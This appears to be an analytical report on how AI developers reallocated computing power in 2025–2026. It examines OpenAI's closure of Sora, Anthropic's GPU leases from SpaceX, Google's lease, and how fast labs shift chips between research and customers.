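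OpenAI explained the closure only briefly. In a statement quoted in 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day*, it said that "compute demand grows" and that the Sora researchers would keep working on simulating the physical world. A spokeswoman told Jin and Toonkel that OpenAI was giving computing power to whatever produced the most long-term economic value. Altman praised employees for accepting "difficult trade-offs".

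Heath (2026) wrote in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that OpenAI was making trade-offs in dividing compute among research, product launches and serving users. According to The Information, employees had complained that Sora was a drag on the company's computing resources.

### What Sora cost to run

Video needs so much computing power partly because length and picture size multiply. 雷峰网's *Sora 为什么输给 Codex？* explains that a video model divides a clip into small blocks of space and time, so the number of blocks depends on length × height × width. Doubling all three gives eight times as many blocks. The model starts from random noise and refines the whole clip over many rounds. Because the clip changes in every round, the model can't reuse much of its earlier work, whereas a language model can store and reuse what it has computed about earlier text.

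Forbes published the $15 million estimate in November 2025. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, assumed that a 10-second video took about 40 minutes of total GPU time across four chips, at just under $2 per GPU-hour, or about $1.30 a video. Forbes then assumed that a quarter of 4.5 million users made 10 videos a day each, which gives about 11 million videos and a daily cost of nearly $15 million.

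The cost per video is plausible. Windows Central, which quotes the calculation, notes that OpenAI charged developers $1 for a 10-second video. If that price included a profit, the video cost OpenAI less than $1.

The estimated number of videos is much less well supported. The 4.5 million users seem to have been downloads, since *Sora's Compute Bill May Be $15 Million a Day, Analysts Estimate*, from Particle.news, gives a similar figure for total downloads by Halloween. Data from the web-traffic company Similarweb, quoted by Jin and Toonkel, show that the number of users peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000. Even at the peak, users would have had to make an average of more than 11 videos a day to reach the estimated number.

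The estimate also implies that making 11.25 million videos a day, at 40 GPU-minutes each, kept 312,500 GPUs busy around the clock. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025 would have run roughly 1.27 million chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, so Sora would have used about a quarter of them. OpenAI is unlikely to have given that much to an app that people could join only by invitation.

The $1 million figure comes from Jin and Toonkel, who reported on 29 March 2026 that Sora was losing roughly that much a day. They cite one unnamed person and do not say how the figure was calculated. It is a loss, so Sora's daily cost must have been higher by whatever it earned, although The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* presents the figure as the cost.

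Still, the lower figure is better supported, at least for early 2026, because it fits the number of users. At $1.30 each, $1 million pays for about 770,000 videos, or one and a half a day for each of 500,000 people. The Forbes figure was at best a rough guess about the app's first weeks, but Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) repeated it the day after the closure as the amount OpenAI "spends".

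By the time of the Forbes estimate, OpenAI had begun rationing Sora. Particle.news reports a limit of 30 free videos a day, with about ten more for $4. If each video cost OpenAI $1.30, a user who made all 30 free videos cost the company $39 a day, and it lost about 90 cents on each extra video it sold. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, had called the economics "completely unsustainable" in a 30 October post quoted in Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*.

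OpenAI later cut the free allowance to about five 10-second videos a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI. That would have reduced the cost of serving the heaviest free users by more than 80%, but OpenAI still closed Sora.

### The computing OpenAI avoided

If the entire $1 million daily loss went to chips at $2 an hour, it would have paid for about 21,000 of them, less than 2% of OpenAI's estimated total. OpenAI added that many about every nine days on average in 2025. Closing a famous product and losing Disney's investment seems like a lot to give up for so few chips.

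But the decision also covered computing power that Sora had not yet used. Jin and Toonkel report that the Sora team was about to start training a new model to generate videos inside ChatGPT. Video models cost far more to create than language models, and OpenAI cancelled the training run after working out what it would cost.

Serving that model could have taken even more computing power. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025. If 1% of that many people had each made one video a day, at 40 minutes of GPU time per video, they would have occupied about 111,000 GPUs, more than five times as many as the app probably used.

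The Sora team's research also used chips. Jin and Toonkel write that OpenAI's researchers can see on an internal dashboard how the company divides chips among groups, and that some were surprised by how many the Sora team received. They don't give the number or say how it was split between research and serving users. The closure may therefore have freed many more than 21,000 chips, but its largest effect was probably to keep OpenAI from committing more chips to video.

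### Where the chips went

On the day OpenAI announced the closure, Altman told staff that the company had finished pretraining its next major model, code-named Spud. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. OpenAI therefore can't have used Sora's chips to pretrain Spud unless it had moved them before the announcement.

Spud needed more training. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a podcast interview published by Kantrowitz, Brockman described Spud as a new base model, to be followed by reinforcement learning and a final stage in which researchers refine its behaviour. Sora's chips could have helped with this work, much of which consists of running the model.

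The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* says that OpenAI closed Sora to free capacity for Spud "and other priorities", which could include later training. But the more detailed accounts suggest that the capacity was for serving customers. Jin and Toonkel write that OpenAI needed the chips for the coding and enterprise products that would run on Spud. Heath names the same kinds of product, including Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, without tying them to Spud.

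OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 30 days after the Sora announcement. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies Spud as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the date when developers got access.

| Date in 2026 | Sora | Spud |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | OpenAI announces the closure | Altman tells staff that pretraining is finished |
| 23 April | | OpenAI releases it as GPT-5.5 |
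| 24 April | | Developers get access |
| 26 April | App and website close | |
| 24 September | Scheduled end of developer access | |

Any chips that served the Sora app until its last day became free three days after GPT-5.5 came out, too late to help train the model, though they could help serve its users. OpenAI could have moved other chips sooner, especially those it had set aside for the cancelled video model, and these might well have gone to Spud's later training.

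*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives a different timeline, in which OpenAI reportedly diverted Sora's chips to running Spud before it announced the closure. The Journal article, which contains most of the same details, says only that OpenAI needed to free computing power. OpenAI can't have moved all the chips by then, because people could use the app for another month. It may have moved some, since use had fallen by half and each user had a smaller allowance. Spud wasn't yet available to customers, though, so any chips running it in March were doing training, testing or internal work.

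The sources therefore best support the view that OpenAI wanted Sora's chips mainly to serve coding and business customers, first with its existing models and then with GPT-5.5. Nobody has published figures showing where the chips went.

### Brockman's explanation

Brockman gave the fullest account of the decision in his April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz. He said OpenAI had two top priorities: a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for people. "We are not even going to have enough compute to fund those two things," he said, and so the company couldn't possibly get to all the other uses of AI.

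Outsiders can learn from that how OpenAI ranked its products, but very little about how short of computing power it was. A lab can nearly always use more chips for its first two priorities, and Brockman had long argued that OpenAI needed more chips.

His second argument was that Sora's models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, and that it was hard to sustain two branches with limited compute. OpenAI can use an improved GPT model for chat, coding and speech, while improvements to Sora's models mostly helped Sora itself. According to Jin and Toonkel, some OpenAI researchers had similarly complained that video tools did nothing to improve the language models.

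This helps explain why OpenAI kept ChatGPT's image generator, which also needs a lot of computing power. Brockman said it was very popular and the company could keep investing in it because it was based on the GPT architecture. The two products differed in both popularity and technology, and it isn't clear which difference mattered more.

Brockman said OpenAI was continuing the Sora research for robotics, so the team presumably kept some of its chips. When Kantrowitz asked him whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on the GPT models, he answered, "absolutely, yes".

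He also said that the pain of deciding how to allocate compute "goes up, not down, over time", even though OpenAI was adding chips quickly. He reasoned that better models make more uses worthwhile. A year earlier, few businesses would have paid for an AI to work on software for hours. Once many would pay for this, every chip used to make videos could be put to more valuable use.

### Other reasons for closing Sora

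Falling use is another possible explanation for the closure. Downloads had dropped 45% by January, according to a TechCrunch figure cited by Axios, and the number of users had halved. But an app with fewer users also needs fewer chips, so the decline meant that closing Sora would free fewer of them. The decline made the closure easier mainly because fewer people would be upset.

The decline also doesn't explain the timing. Heath recalls that seven weeks before the closure, when use had already fallen, Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, said in a podcast interview that Sora was "really nailing creation" and hinted that it would come to ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing a business version with companies such as Disney and was weeks away from being able to license it to Hollywood studios. The company updated Sora's content policies the day before it announced the closure.

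Competition in coding fits the timing better. According to Jin and Toonkel, OpenAI fell further behind Anthropic early in 2026 and began looking for projects it could give less priority. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that, the week before the closure, Simo told employees to pause "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users. This explanation is compatible with the shortage of chips, because Anthropic's success gave OpenAI a reason to want more computing power for Codex, and closing Sora was one way to get it.

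Sora's losses were probably a smaller consideration. Disney's $1 billion would have covered a loss of $1 million a day for nearly three years. But Disney would have received a stake in OpenAI in return, and the planned video model would have increased the losses. OpenAI may have worried more about those future costs than about the current ones.

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026) quotes the Journal's report that the company was refocusing on business and coding before a possible sale as early as the fourth quarter. Investors would probably have preferred growing sales of coding tools to an unprofitable video app. OpenAI has since postponed the sale to 2027, but it still told staff in December to treat revenue growth as their "North Star", according to Yildirim's *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and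 It's Not More Users* (2026). So the pressure to earn more from each chip has continued despite the delay.

Altman has continued to blame the closure on a shortage of computing power. In July he said that Sora "would have been super successful" but that OpenAI had cut it to free compute for coding (Podcast Alpha, 2026, *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute*). He said much the same on another podcast in August. The explanation is flattering, because the app had lost half its users and a chief executive would rather have sacrificed a promising product than launched a failure. The employees' complaints are better evidence because they came before the closure and so were not made to defend it.

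Altman also described how OpenAI had ended up with so many projects. In early 2025 the company was buying a great deal of computing power and feared that revenue might not keep pace. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by 龙, reports that OpenAI expanded into consumer apps and media partly to have a use for its GPUs if its main business grew slowly. Altman said this now sounded absurd because revenue across the industry had grown so steeply. If Sora was one of these projects, OpenAI launched it partly to use spare GPUs, then closed it because of a shortage.

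By October OpenAI was discussing a plan to bring Sora back, which The Information reported in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI would hand the technology to a startup founded by Peebles, the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and a former Dropbox finance chief, which would turn it into a tool for filmmakers. OpenAI and the startup hadn't agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the model's weights. If it did, and supplied its own chips, Sora could return without taking any from Codex.

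## SpaceX's leases to Anthropic, 2026: a developer rents its clusters to a competitor

Anthropic rented chips from a competitor, whereas OpenAI had freed up chips for its coding customers by closing one of its own products. In May 2026 Anthropic leased an entire data centre from SpaceX, which three months earlier had acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models. Anthropic relaxed its usage limits the same day, though most of the chips can't have been ready for it yet. SpaceX said it was renting out capacity it didn't need, but by November it was reportedly setting aside one of its own AI products while renting chips to its rivals.

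### The terms

The data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The Information put that at about a sixth of OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic soon added newer chips at SpaceX's second site, Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5.

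SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe the deal to investors. It gave these terms in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June amendment to its prospectus:

- Anthropic gets about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, which implies roughly 100,000 at Colossus II.
- It pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brings the capacity into service.
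- After the first three months, either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

The price works out to about $3,850 per GPU per month, or $5.27 an hour. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour for its H800s in early 2025, but many of SpaceX's chips are newer and more powerful.

The payments would total nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), but the notice period makes that total much less certain. Under the June terms, neither company could leave the deal before about November, but after that Anthropic could lose all 325,000 GPUs within three months.

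Musk claimed on X that SpaceX could also "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity (post reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). SpaceX's summary for investors doesn't mention this condition. SpaceX would hardly need it, because it can end the leases with 90 days' notice without giving a reason.

### How the limits rose on the first day

Anthropic announced the lease at a developer conference on 6 May. Amodei said on stage that the deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

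| Date in 2026 | SpaceX's chips | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic expects access to Colossus 1 "within the month" | Five-hour limits for Claude Code double, the peak-hour reduction ends, and developers get higher limits for Opus models |
| 13 May | | Weekly limits rise by half |
| June | Anthropic adds chips at Colossus II | |
| July | The full monthly fee begins | |

Anthropic was probably using few of SpaceX's chips when the lease was announced on 6 May. Musk wrote that he was "ok leasing Colossus 1" only after spending much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff. SpaceX had already installed the GPUs, and Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia hardware, so some machines could have been answering users within days. But Anthropic would still have had to connect the site to its own systems, secure it and test it. It might have had a few thousand GPUs working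 by the announcement, but it is very unlikely to have had 220,000.

Anthropic also credited its "other recent compute deals" for the higher limits. One was with Amazon, which was due to supply nearly a gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026, about three times as much as Colossus 1. Some of it may have arrived by May. The Google TPUs can't have contributed, because they weren't due until 2027. According to Rao, Anthropic had added little compute in the first quarter, so any new supply would have had to come in April or early May.

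Another possibility is that Anthropic drew on chips it already had. A lab that expects a long shortage needs to keep some capacity in reserve for sudden peaks. If it knows 220,000 GPUs are coming within weeks, it can use up the reserve or borrow chips from staff and researchers until the new ones arrive. Rao described such switches as possible within a day.

The first increase also needed less computing power than it seems, because Anthropic didn't raise the weekly limits until 13 May. Suppose a subscriber can use 10 units of computing every five hours and 100 units a week. Doubling the five-hour limit lets someone who works one session a day, five days a week, use up to 100 units a week instead of 50. Someone who already uses all 100 units can use them faster, but gets no more in total until the weekly limit rises to 150.

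Anthropic therefore waited a week before it let its heaviest subscribers use more in total. More of SpaceX's chips could have been ready by then. Ending the peak-hour reduction was riskier because it added demand at the busiest time of day.

Most likely, existing chips, perhaps with some from Amazon, handled the extra demand at first, and Anthropic was willing to run them closer to their limits because it knew SpaceX's chips were coming. Anthropic hasn't said how much each source contributed.

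SpaceX's accounts suggest that its chips arrived quickly. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that an unnamed "Customer B", apparently Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's $7.8 billion revenue in the second quarter. That is about $1.5 billion, or 60% of what Anthropic would have paid for two full months. The fee may not have risen exactly in step with the number of chips, but Anthropic is unlikely to have paid that much for a small part of the capacity.

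Anthropic planned to use the leased chips mainly to serve Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Its researchers could still benefit, because when Anthropic moves customers onto SpaceX's GPUs, it can develop models on the TPUs or Trainium chips that had been serving them.

### Were SpaceX's machines idle?

Musk said he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus II. According to Digital Today, TechCrunch described Colossus 1 as left idle. In the first version of its prospectus, SpaceX called the lease a way to "monetize unused compute capacity".

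Bloomberg gave a less flattering explanation in June, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It reported that SpaceX had trouble using the site for Grok. Engineers ran into delays linking it to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and its network equipment was ageing.

Colossus 1 also contains several kinds of GPU. The company's announcement, reproduced in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center*, lists H100s, H200s and the newer GB200s. Mixing chips is a problem for a large training run because every chip has to wait for the slowest. If half of them finish their share in one second and the other half need two, every step takes two seconds and the faster chips are idle half the time. Engineers can give the faster chips more of the work, but that complicates the software.

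Mixing chip types matters much less for serving users. A lab can put one copy of a finished model on H100s and another on GB200s, and the faster group answers more requests. Colossus 1 could therefore be worth billions of dollars a year to Anthropic even if SpaceX could do little with it. Colossus II has only Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which makes it much better for training, as Tom's Hardware explains.

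Bloomberg's account contradicts the claim that SpaceX simply had spare chips. But it supports the view that Grok's researchers lost little when SpaceX leased out Colossus 1, because they had already given up using it for their largest jobs.

SpaceX may still have been using some of the site to serve customers. The night before the announcement, xAI told developers it would retire eight Grok models on 15 May. One developer complained that he had just spent time and money moving to one of them, which was only about six months old and had no cheap replacement. Willison asked whether xAI had been running these models at Colossus 1. If it had, it may have cut off its own customers to make room for Anthropic's. The timing is suspicious, but several of the models were old, and companies regularly retire old models.

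The accounts of demand for Grok also conflict. Digital Today, still citing TechCrunch, says use fell sharply after a controversy over image generation earlier in the year. SpaceX's prospectus shows monthly users of Grok's features rising from 89 million in December to 117 million in March. That count includes people who used Grok inside the social network X and doesn't measure how much each person used it, so the load on the chips could still have fallen.

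The chips at Colossus II are harder to describe as idle, because they were SpaceX's best chips for training and were at the site where it was building Grok 5. By June the company had also dropped the word "unused" from its prospectus and wrote instead that it was renting out "a portion of the compute capacity". It said it still had enough capacity for its own training and serving, and could take back the leased capacity if needed.

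SpaceX was adding chips fast enough for both statements to be true. SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceX's computing capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter, up from 0.4 a year earlier. If every leased chip needs as much power as those at Colossus 1, Anthropic's 325,000 chips would use about 0.44 gigawatts. SpaceX would still have about 0.96 gigawatts, more than twice its capacity a year earlier. So the first leases probably didn't shrink Grok's research, though they did limit how much it could grow.

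SpaceX had a strong financial reason to accept that limit. Its AI business, which includes X, made an operating loss of nearly $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $818 million, or about $273 million a month. Anthropic would pay more than four times that monthly revenue. The Information noted that investors would scrutinise the losses when SpaceX sold shares. SpaceX had already agreed in April to supply computing power to Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that it later agreed to buy.

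### Google, and a warning about wasted GPUs

A month after the Anthropic announcement, SpaceX signed a second large customer. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026). That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, more than twice Anthropic's average. The filing quoted there doesn't list which chips Google gets, but newer chips would account for part of the price difference.

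SpaceX had to deliver by 30 September. If it was more than a month late, Google could leave or pay less for whatever was available, and after 31 December either company could end the contract with 90 days' notice (PYMNTS's *Google Agrees to Pay SpaceX $920 Million Monthly for AI Compute*). Fortune (2026) calculated that the two contracts together could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total 2025 revenue.

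The two leases would be worth about $75 billion together if both ran to the end. SiliconANGLE reports only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements SpaceX signed that quarter, probably because SpaceX counted only the part its tenants couldn't cancel.

Anthropic kept renting more computing power from SpaceX. Its filings show agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a November New York Times report that Anthropic's payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered the last of the order in December. The Times put Google's payments at roughly $800 million, less than the $920 million in the filing. SpaceX may have delivered fewer chips than planned, or the newspaper's figure may be imprecise.

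The machines that sat idle in May can't account for an increase this large. The additional $1.85 billion a month would rent about 480,000 GPUs at the average price in Anthropic's first lease, or 220,000 at the price in Google's. Anthropic already had all of Colossus 1, so SpaceX must have installed new chips for Anthropic or taken some from its own teams. It could have used any new chips for Grok instead.

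The Times also reported, citing three people, that Musk had told staff SpaceX was falling behind in AI. He said that the money each chip earned mattered most, not the benchmark scores of SpaceX's models, and that companies that couldn't cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out. He reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026)).

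Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, reports that Musk warned engineers they could lose their jobs for "wasting GPUs" and that he set aside internal projects such as Grok Imagine, SpaceX's image and video generator. By then, rentals to Anthropic and Google brought in more than half of the company's revenue.

Because tenants will pay these prices, every internal project has an obvious cost in lost rent. An experiment that uses 1,000 GPUs for a week gives up about $890,000 at Anthropic's original average price, or $1.9 million at Google's. A researcher can seldom show that one experiment will bring in that much. SpaceX could still take its chips back with 90 days' notice, but it would lose billions of dollars in rent. Tenants can leave just as quickly, and Ehsan (2026) argues in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* that this could undo SpaceX's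 whole strategy of renting to rivals.

Leasing therefore seems to have begun with machines that SpaceX could hardly use and then grown until it competed with the company's own work. The evidence for how it began is good, because Musk's posts, the prospectus and Bloomberg's report broadly agree. The claim that leasing later competed with SpaceX's own work depends more on anonymous accounts of what Musk told his staff. Those accounts don't include how many chips Grok Imagine used or whether a tenant got them, and Musk might have set Grok Imagine aside anyway if it was losing money.

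### What fast rental cost Anthropic

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to the $5 billion it spent on short-term compute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That spending was about half of its compute and infrastructure bill for the quarter.

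Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter to $17 billion, an increase of about $5.4 billion. The chips it rented short-term cost nearly that much. They may still have been worth renting, because without them Anthropic would have had to turn customers away or limit their usage again, and some would have gone to OpenAI.

吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, reports another unusual cost besides short-term compute, about $2 billion in non-cash costs for a programme that matches donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion, even after paying for the short-term chips. The rental was the larger expense, but removing either one would have turned the loss into a profit.

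It isn't clear how much of the $5 billion went to SpaceX. At the price in the original agreements, Anthropic would have owed SpaceX $3.75 billion for the quarter. The agreements run for three years but allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could reasonably have classified them as short-term or long-term. If it classified them as short-term, SpaceX received most of the $5 billion.

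### Other developers with servers to spare

In December, when SpaceX was due to deliver the last of Anthropic's order, GPU rental brokers said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* asked whether these companies had committed to too many servers. The brokers earn money from such deals and see only part of the market, so their remarks don't show how much capacity was available.

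One company can be short of computing power while another has more than it needs. A startup that ordered too many servers can recover some of the money by renting them out.

A large lab could get chips at short notice from a startup's spare servers, but those servers probably couldn't replace a site like Colossus 1. A few hundred machines in scattered locations could run copies of a finished model or small experiments, but not a large training run.

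## How fast and how far the companies moved computing power

OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and SpaceX shifted or rationed computing power in at least ten documented episodes between February 2025 and October 2026.

| Date | Company | Direction | Means | Time taken | Amount disclosed | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek | Serving to research at night, and back by day | Reallocation | Within a day | 278 nodes serving at the peak, 51 fewer on average | Company's technical overview |
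| February–March 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-4.5) | New chips to serving | Staged release | Six days | "Tens of thousands" of GPUs | Altman's post |
| March 2025 | OpenAI (images) | Research to serving | Reallocation, alongside rate limits | Probably days; return unknown | None | Executives' remarks two and nine months later |
| July–August 2025 | Anthropic | Less use by heavy subscribers | Weekly cap | About a month's notice | None | Email to subscribers |
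| August 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-5) | New chips; research's share not given | Expansion, with an order of priority for customers | Five months planned | Fleet to double, from an undisclosed size | Altman's post |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Customers' use from busy to quiet hours | Session limits | Same day | None | Employee's post |
| March–September 2026 | OpenAI (Sora) | Video to coding and business products | Closure | 33 days for the app, six months for developers | None | Company posts and unnamed sources |
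| May 2026 | Anthropic | Between serving and model development, both ways | Reallocation | Within a day | None | Finance chief's interview |
| May 2026 | SpaceX and Anthropic | From one developer to another | Lease | Weeks | About 325,000 GPUs | Announcement and filing |
| June–October 2026 | SpaceX and Google | From one developer to another | Lease | About four months | About 110,000 GPUs | Filing |

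### From hours to months

Usage limits take effect fastest, though they add no capacity. OpenAI limited image generation and Anthropic tightened its peak-hour allowance, each on the day it announced the change, because neither company had to change any hardware. Anthropic's weekly cap took a month only because the company gave subscribers notice.

Moving computing power from research to serving users takes between a few hours and a few days. This is slower than limiting usage because somebody has to choose which jobs to stop, but it gives customers more service.

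New chips take days or weeks to arrive if the company has already ordered them and much longer if it hasn't. The chips needed to offer GPT-4.5 to a second group of subscribers were due within a week, whereas the TPUs that Anthropic ordered in April 2026 won't start to arrive until 2027.

Moving computing power by closing a product or leasing chips takes weeks or months. OpenAI had to give Sora's users and developers time to leave. Anthropic expected access to Colossus 1 within the month because SpaceX had already installed the machines. Google's lease, however, was due to start about four months after the companies signed it. Getting leased chips back can take longer than handing them over. SpaceX has to give Anthropic 90 days' notice before taking its chips back, whereas DeepSeek took its own nodes back from researchers every day.

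The slower measures also seem to provide more chips. DeepSeek is the only company that has published the size of an internal transfer, which averaged about 410 chips. SpaceX leased Anthropic nearly 800 times as many. Part of that difference comes from disclosure rules, because a company selling shares has to describe a large lease to investors but can move its own chips without telling anyone. Still, companies appear to use the fast measures to get by until the slow ones take effect. Anthropic's peak-hour restriction lasted about six weeks and ended on the day the company announced the SpaceX lease.

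### Deciding, switching and noticing

Switching the machines is probably the shortest part of a reallocation. If the software is ready, a node can change jobs in minutes.

Deciding can take far longer. If the people who divide a lab's chips meet once a week, their next meeting will come three and a half days, on average, after a surge that starts at a random time. If they meet daily, the average wait is 12 hours. Even daily meetings are too infrequent to switch a chip from customers in the morning to researchers in the afternoon, so Anthropic and DeepSeek must make such changes by a fixed schedule or an automatic rule.

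DeepSeek's nightly routine is only indirect evidence of how quickly a lab could respond to a surprise. Engineers working to a schedule can prepare because they know in advance which jobs will stop, but they don't get that warning when a launch goes viral.

Users notice a new limit the first time they reach it, and researchers notice a loss of chips when their jobs have to wait. Outsiders may never notice that researchers have lost chips, because research results take months to reach the public. When Epoch AI compares developers' spending with the resulting models, it matches each period's spending to models released a quarter later.

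Suppose a lab takes a fifth of its research chips for three weeks. If every project gives up the same share, each loses about four days of work, and a model due in three months might come out four days late. Nobody outside the lab could tell that apart from an ordinary delay. If the lab instead gets the same number of chips by pausing one large training run, that run falls three weeks behind and the other projects lose nothing.

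### Whether a large share can move within days

A lab can move a large share of its chips within days only if individual chips switch quickly and most of the fleet can switch. Some of these episodes suggest that labs can do this, but the evidence would be much stronger if a company had done it on a large scale.

There is reasonable evidence for how fast the companies moved computing power. DeepSeek described its routine in a technical document, Krishna Rao said much the same about Anthropic, and OpenAI needed the extra capacity for its image generator within the first week after launch.

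It is less clear how much of a fleet can switch. Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs, and much of that work may be easy to interrupt. But some chips are outside a lab's control. Epoch AI estimates that the machines Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own customers may have equaled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI probably couldn't have used those machines for research.

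Nobody has documented a large transfer. DeepSeek's 18% is a share of the nodes that served customers at the peak, and the company didn't give the size of its whole fleet. By a rough calculation, OpenAI's image generator could have taken between 2% and 23% of researchers' chips on average in its first week. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI, out of about $6.8 billion on cloud compute. If it divided its chips in the same proportions, researchers had about 300,000 of its estimated 400,000. Generating the images used an estimated 7,000 to 69,000 chips on average that week, and the calculation assumes that all of them came from research.

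The true figure was probably towards the lower end, because new GPUs and the rebuilt generator probably met part of the demand. But an average doesn't show how much computing power was needed in the busiest hours. A lab can probably move a few percent of its chips within days. It may be able to move much more, but no published figure shows a lab doing so.

### Whether customers come before research

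OpenAI's transfer in March 2025 suggests that customers take priority over research when chips are short. Anthropic's minimum for model development is compatible with this, although it suggests the opposite priority. A lab that uses 70 of its 100 chips for research and promises never to go below 40 can still move 30 from research to customers. Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on research, so it may have had plenty of room to make a transfer like OpenAI's.

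Rao's statement is also the only evidence outsiders have for the minimum, and companies don't always keep such commitments. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to work on controlling the most dangerous kind of AI. The team responsible never received it, according to unnamed sources cited by Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Breaking a promise to one team didn't necessarily leave research as a whole with less. But the shortfall became known through people familiar with the team's work, because no published figures would have shown it.

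Usage limits and delayed access are evidence that labs don't always put customers ahead of research, because a lab could have served those customers with research chips. OpenAI made some customers wait for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Anthropic imposed its weekly cap and its peak-hour restriction. Companies therefore delayed or limited customers' access on four occasions, and admitted taking chips from researchers on only one. But they may have restricted customers and taken research chips at the same time.

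Sora's closure doesn't help settle whether OpenAI put customers ahead of research. The company chose coding over video, and gave up both a product and a planned training run.

Use by a company's own staff could also take a lot of computing power from customers and training runs without anyone deciding to reallocate chips. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices developers pay, was recently doubling about every month. If such use took 1% of a company's computing power and kept doubling at that rate, it would take 16% after four months.

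### Microsoft's order of priority

Microsoft sells computing power through its Azure cloud service, builds its own AI products and does AI research, so it also has to choose how to divide its computing power. On its earnings call of 28 January 2026, an analyst said investors were worried that capital spending was growing faster than expected and Azure perhaps more slowly. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, replied that if she had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters, its growth figure "would have been over 40". Azure's revenue grew 39%, or 38% at constant exchange rates.

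If Azure's revenue a year earlier was 100, it had reached 138 at constant exchange rates and would have passed 140 with the extra GPUs. Microsoft therefore gave up at least 1.4% of Azure's quarterly revenue, or at least 0.7% if the 40% figure included currency changes. These are minimums because Hood didn't say how far growth would have exceeded 40%. GPUs that arrived late in the quarter would have brought in revenue for only a few weeks, so the effect over a full quarter would have been larger.

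Hood said Microsoft first provides computing power for its own products, such as the Copilot assistants for office work and programming. Research and product development come next, and Azure gets the remainder. Research therefore ranks behind paying Copilot customers but ahead of Azure customers. An AI lab could also rank research between groups of users, since its free users, subscribers and developers differ greatly in their value to the company.

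Hood's 40% figure describes where Microsoft installed new chips, so it is weak evidence of how fast the company could move old ones. She did report one reallocation, in which efficiency gains let Microsoft move some capacity to Azure and earn money from it within the quarter. Azure's growth was only slightly above expectations, so the shift was probably small compared with the whole service. Hood also said customers had already contracted for most of the useful life of many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying. Microsoft can't easily take those back for research.

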